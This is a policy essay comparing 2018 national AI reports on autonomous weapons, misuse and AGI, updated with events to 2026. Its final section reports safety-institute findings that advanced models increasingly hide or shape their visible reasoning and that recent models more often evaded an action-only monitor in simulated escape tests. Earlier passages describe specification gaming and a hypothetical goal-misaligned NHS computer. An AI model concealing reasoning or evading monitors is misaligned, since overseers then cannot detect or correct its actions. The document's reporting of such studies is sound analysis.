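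The Lords called the British definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, made the same complaint in *Lords AI committee*, arguing that the definition confined such weapons to science fiction. The Lords wanted a panel of military and AI experts to bring the definition into line within eight months. The government answered that the ministry had "no plans to change the definition", and noted that the UN talks had not yet agreed on one. This reply was circular, since the Lords had complained that the British definition was an obstacle to agreement.

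That July, Article 36 found "some welcome flexibility" in a new Ministry of Defence paper and gave the Lords part of the credit (*Shifting definitions*, 2018). By April 2024 the government's argument had changed. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), it argued that humanitarian law already governed these weapons, and that states which ignore the law could use a definition to restrict the research of states which obey it. Any arms treaty carries that second risk, but this is a reason not to sign a bad treaty, and states cannot tell whether a treaty is bad until they know what it covers.

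### The Lords' fifth principle and a treaty ban

By the time of the Lords' report, 22 countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The British government opposed one because it considered existing international law sufficient. That position is hard to reconcile with the last principle of the Lords' proposed AI Code, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Taken literally, the principle rules out any weapon that chooses human targets for itself.

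A government could accept the principle and still oppose a ban because it expected other states to violate it. It could also claim that none of its weapons was autonomous, which the British definition made very easy. The committee avoided the problem by asking for a new definition "regardless of the merits or otherwise of an international ban". Stopping there is odd, because people who think something should never happen usually have a view on whether the law should forbid it.

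The word "deceive" also causes problems. In the committee's imagined day, a customer rings the bank and talks to Sarah, who turns out to be software. The customer is slightly unnerved but does not mind. The principle seems to forbid Sarah too, which suggests that the committee wrote it as a statement of values and did not test it on cases.

### Villani's alternative

Villani proposed a scale of autonomy to get around the dispute over definitions. Negotiators could then ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. Sharkey described a similar scale to the Lords. He put missiles such as the British Brimstone, which can change course but pursue a target that a person has chosen, at the lower end. Next came the Patriot, which gives a human a brief chance to veto, and finally weapons that seek out their own targets. A scale makes it harder for a government to evade the issue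 through its choice of definition, although a ban would still need a cutoff somewhere on the scale.

Villani also insisted that human beings remain responsible for the use of lethal force. This responsibility has to be more than formal to mean much. An officer who launches a Harpy is responsible for the launch, but may know very little about what it will hit an hour later.

At the same time, he wanted France to continue military research on AI, and he proposed an observatory to work against the spread of autonomous weapons. These aims are compatible, as France had long kept its own nuclear weapons while supporting nuclear non-proliferation, but other countries may not find the combination persuasive. The observatory would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium. A drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that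 does not, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. An observatory could still be of some use by collecting evidence from battlefields and recording what states say about their own weapons.

### The European Commission and NITI Aayog

The Commission said little about misuse. It acknowledged that people can use AI maliciously, listed criminal use and attacks among the risks, and counted anticipating cyberattacks among the benefits. It proposed nothing comparable to the Lords' condition on research funding. On weapons, it observed that international bodies had begun to discuss AI in the military domain, but took no position. Defence is mainly a matter for the member states, which explains some of this reticence but not the thin treatment of crime, since the Commission funded AI research and could have attached conditions to the money.

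NITI Aayog treated AI mainly as a protection against attack, for example as a way to find weak points in the computer systems of smart cities. It did not analyse how criminals might use the same tools, and it proposed no policy on autonomous weapons. The defence ministry had a separate AI task force, which may explain why NITI Aayog left weapons out. The omission is still striking because an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2018.

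### The position in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought ordinary good practice would stop nearly all of them. This is close to the main forecast of Brundage and colleagues, who expected familiar attacks to become cheaper.

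New kinds of attack may soon follow. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, doing original security research along the way. A typical run by the newer model cost only $168. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were at work, and a set-up mistake gave the models some extra access.

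The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent years trying to define these weapons, a problem the Lords' witnesses had been unable to solve. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could meet this description even if a person had set the target's parameters.

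The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the new wording concerns what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. When people pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target, but the wording applies when they specify only a class of targets and the weapon finds its own within that class. A Harpy sent to look for radars would therefore qualify. Britain welcomed the report, so more than eight years after the Lords asked for a definition within eight months, it has joined a consensus on roughly the kind they wanted.

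The states agreed much less on what to do about the weapons. The report requires human judgement and control over the weapons so that their use complies with international law, but Russia held that each state should decide what form that control takes and saw no need for new prohibitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations.

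The treaty's members met in November to make the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged them to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force, but they agreed to continue talks. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

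## General AI and superintelligence: why the reports set them aside

None of the four documents proposed a way to prevent loss of control. The House of Lords committee did explain why. It limited its report to narrow AI because all the recent progress had been in that area, and it saw "little to no progress" towards AGI. The report's summary mentions superintelligent machines only to conclude that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

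Villani was more dismissive and wrote of the "myth of Singularity". The Singularity is the idea that machines will one day improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or direct what happens. Villani did want humans to stay in charge, but he meant judges, police officers and soldiers who use narrow systems. NITI Aayog defined AGI and superintelligence but based no policy on either. The European Commission used neither term. It came closest when it discussed robots that keep learning after they are sold, which it treated as a product liability issue.

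### The Lords' argument

The committee never set out its reasoning in one place, but it comes to something like this:

1. AGI is a long way off.
2. Talking about it distracts people from the harm that AI already does.
3. Policy should therefore deal with the harm that AI already does.

### How remote was AGI?

The committee cited only one submission as evidence of the lack of progress, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. His view was probably close to that of most of his colleagues, and the history of the field gave reason for caution. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had predicted that researchers would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if ever, and no one had built it by the end of the century.

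Bryson, another sceptic, complained in *Tomorrow comes today* of alarmist sentiments that had little bearing on the risks AI actually presented "or may yet present". In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace (2017) told the committee on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that there was little or no evidence for fears such as human extinction. But he also listed bias and loss of privacy as exaggerated fears, and the committee took both very seriously, so it evidently did not trust his general sense of what was exaggerated.

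The committee also received warnings. Beard and colleagues from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge devoted one of the three sections of their *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) to the possibility that future advances would pose a catastrophic risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a commentary by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford was explicit about long-term safety in its written evidence and offered to help with policy. The institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not go into the risks when he appeared as a witness.

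He had said more elsewhere in Parliament. On 19 July 2017, the day the committee issued its call for evidence, two informal groups of MPs and peers met to discuss how to make AI safe, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Lord Rees, an astronomer and co-founder of the Cambridge centre, chaired the meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that Bostrom contradicted the earlier speakers and argued that there was a very real chance of a superior general AI.

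The best evidence on timing came from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, by about 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years.

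The 45-year estimate seems to support the Lords, but the 10 percent chance over nine years does not. That is more than 1 percent a year, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

Neither figure is very solid, though. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the 50 percent date moved to 122 years away. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two answers should have been nearly the same. If the researchers had a firm idea of the date, the wording would not have shifted it by 77 years. Answers also varied by region, with respondents from Asia expecting machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The survey mostly shows that the experts did not know, which weakens the claim that such machines are "remote" as much as the claim that they are coming "soon".

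The Entrepreneurs Network used the survey to criticise the Lords the day after they reported. It claimed that 14 percent of experts thought AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile", without explaining how it got that number. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The Network also recalled that Lord Kelvin had ruled out heavier-than-air flight eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Lord Rutherford had called atomic power "moonshine". But eminent people have also wrongly predicted that advances were imminent, as Minsky did, so past mistakes cannot settle the question.

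Later events favored the critics. The surveyed researchers had expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, but teachers were already complaining about machine-written essays in early 2023. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey that year with 2,778 researchers, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task had moved earlier, to 2047.

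### Did talk of AGI distract people?

The committee took this argument from witnesses, citing John Naughton, who writes about technology for the *Observer*, and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI. Walsh had campaigned against autonomous weapons, so he was not an uncritical supporter of the industry. Other witnesses who thought the public too frightened of AI also feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, which would make their own work harder. That is a reasonable concern for a company, but it is not evidence that anyone was neglecting present harms.

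The distraction was real in newspaper coverage. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. The committee's members had tried to keep robots out of their own report, but the *Daily Mail* covered it with a headline about killer robots.

It is much less clear that policy suffered. Beard began his evidence by asking who would gain from AI and who would not, before turning to catastrophe. The people most worried about superintelligence were also among the committee's better sources on ordinary crime. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes had just helped to write the report on malicious use that the Lords cited for their example of a fake email.

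### What would have followed

If AGI were 45 years away and talk of it were a nuisance, most of the effort should go into present harms, but some should go into preparing for AGI, because some preparations take a long time. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took until 1982 to get a working barrier across the Thames.

A sceptic could answer that the engineers of 1953 knew how water behaves, whereas nobody in 2018 knew how an AGI would work. Safety research on 2018 systems might therefore have been wasted, and a law might have done harm. Beard himself warned that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

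This is a good reason not to have regulated AGI in 2018, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. For very little money, the government could have paid a few people to follow the research and accepted the Oxford institute's offer of help. None of the committee's 74 recommendations was about AGI.

### The debate of November 2018

Committee members mostly defended their choice when the House of Lords debated the report, according to the official record, Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018). Lord Clement-Jones said they were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk". The Bishop of Oxford said that conscious machines and AGI had kept him awake at night when he first took up the subject, but his mental picture of AI had since changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card. He now thought the earlier risks were probably more than a generation away, and the AI already in use kept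 him awake instead.

Lord Giddens went further and saw "good logical reasons" why general AI would never happen, but he did not say what they were. They would have to rule out general intelligence in machines while allowing it in brains, which is hard to do by logic alone.

Rees, in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, was less certain either way. He pointed out that computers learned from millions of games or pictures, with immediate feedback. He thought that to learn about human behaviour, a machine would have to observe real people in their homes and workplaces, where everything happens far too slowly for it. Machines might never overcome this barrier, but if they did, their much faster thinking could give them advantages over humans. He noted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had reached its goal years before its makers expected, and that the roboticist Rodney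 Brooks still thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

Rees identified a real obstacle, which still slows work on household robots, but developers found a way around it in much other work. Language models learn about people from the enormous amount of text people have written, and the speed at which a computer can read it depends on how much computing power its owner can pay for.

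Lord Reid, a former defence secretary, made one of the most useful contributions, which concerned control rather than dates. He warned of "specification gaming", in which a system achieves its given goal by a method nobody intended. He wanted every such system to have a responsible human controller, with records linking that person to the system's design and testing.

The Earl of Erroll gave the hypothetical example of asking a computer to solve the funding problems of the National Health Service. The computer recommends that more people smoke, because smokers pay far more in tax than their cancers cost, they die earlier and need less care in old age, and smoking reduces obesity by suppressing the appetite.

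The computer in this story answers the question well, but its goal is wrong. A minister can ignore the computer as long as it only makes recommendations, but if it also controls tobacco duty and the health service's advertising, somebody has to notice the mistake and be able to stop it. An ordinary reliability problem can therefore lead to loss of control when people give a more capable system more power to act. The committee obscured this connection by separating mundane risks from remote ones.

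### Red lines in Brussels

At the European level, the HLEG, the Commission's expert group, addressed the subject in its draft guidelines of December 2018. The draft listed some "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The last item was longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group acknowledged in the draft that its members disagreed about the list.

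The final version of April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote. The group noted there that some people counted them among these concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic.

Thomas Metzinger, one of the philosophers in the group, gave his account of the dispute in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were asked to draw up "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked in a friendly way whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Members from industry and their allies then insisted on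 removing the phrase "red lines" as well.

This account comes from one participant, Metzinger, who lost the argument. The group's 52 members had to agree on a text and might well have softened it without any pressure from industry. But the published guidelines are consistent with his account, since they contain concerns and no prohibitions. Metzinger called them lukewarm and deliberately vague, though he also thought they were the best of their kind in the world.

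The EU later turned part of his list into law. The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring but exempts military systems, and it does not ban AI that people cannot control. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control as one of these. The Commission, which had not mentioned the subject in 2018, was supervising companies on it by 2025.

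### From the London proposal to Bletchley

The Lords came closest to discussing the dangers of advanced AI when they wrote about international rivalry. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre had warned them of an "AI arms race", in which countries competing to build more sophisticated systems might disregard safety and ethics. The committee also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In the November debate, Giddens said the race had already begun. He said some 280 million people in China had watched AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the world's best Go player in 2017, and that observers had called the match China's "Sputnik moment".

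The committee thought Britain should steer other countries towards cooperation. It recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would meet "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common ethical framework.

The UK Government quoted this recommendation in its reply but did not mention a summit in its response. It wrote about its new AI bodies and its sector deal, which it said would show global leadership. Lord Henley, the minister who answered the November debate, did not mention a summit either, but spoke of partnerships with India and the World Economic Forum.

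Britain held an AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, almost four years after the committee's deadline. The committee had wanted a summit on the ethics of AI in general, but this one was largely about the danger the committee had set aside. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and gave problems of control as one reason.

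The distraction argument returned in an open letter, in which more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the summit was marginalising people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. They had a point about the guest list, which was far from balanced. But Britain also used the summit to set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models before and after release. The government could have started something similar on a small scale in 2018.

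Later hosts broadened the agenda. After a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France held the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the British government objected that it contained too little on national security and global governance. India held the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised development and wider access to AI, much as NITI Aayog had in 2018. In June 2026 a British minister still listed the summits among the country's main channels for cooperation, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

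The summits have brought rival governments together and produced some shared language about risk, but they have not set binding limits or stopped the AI race. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, was one of two countries that refused to sign the declaration in Paris.

### Remoteness in 2026

Some peers now speak very differently. Fairfax (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, told the House of Lords that AI was arguably the most important subject in the world. In January 2026, according to Hansard's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), he opened a debate on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he feared there might be only about five years to protect humanity from superintelligence. Fairfax does not speak for the whole House, but the House of Lords Library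 also gave loss of control its own heading in its briefing for members.

The claim of "little to no progress" towards AGI is no longer true. A single model can now write software, translate, discuss a medical scan and prove new mathematical theorems, whereas the committee thought of AI as a collection of separate tools. People still disagree about whether to call such a model AGI and how far away superintelligence is.

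*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the AI Security Institute in December 2026, gives better evidence on control. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a supervisor check it for signs of trouble. The institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. In another test, researchers told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods of supervision cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

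The models in the escape test were following instructions, and the barriers were deliberately weak, so the test did not show a loss of control. The result is still relevant to the household assistant that changes the family's passwords. The family can no longer assume the assistant is incapable of doing that, so their safety depends much more on whether it would try and whether anyone would notice in time.
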